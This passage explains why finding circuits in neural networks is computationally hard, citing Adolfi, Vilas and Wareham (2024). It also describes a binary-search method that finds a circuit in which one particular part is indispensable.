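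A short explanation might also exist but be too hard to find. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2024) studied how the work of finding circuits grows with the size of a network. A network with 100 parts has about $10^{30}$ possible circuits, which is too many to test. Some problems with that many possibilities have shortcuts. But for many versions of this problem, including finding the smallest circuit that is enough for a behaviour, they proved that no method can be both fast and correct for every network, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

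These results concern the worst case. Trained networks may be easier to analyse than the hardest possible ones, though nobody has proved that they are. Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier problem that might be worth solving instead. A researcher can list a network's 1,024 parts in any order. The behaviour occurs when all of them are switched on and doesn't when none are, so at some point in the list, switching on one more part must produce it. The researcher tests the first 512 parts, then looks for that point among them if they are enough, and among the rest if they aren't. Ten such tests find a circuit that works but would stop working if it lost one particular part. The circuit may still include hundreds of parts that do nothing, so a researcher can use it to show that one part is indispensable to that circuit, but not to describe the algorithm.
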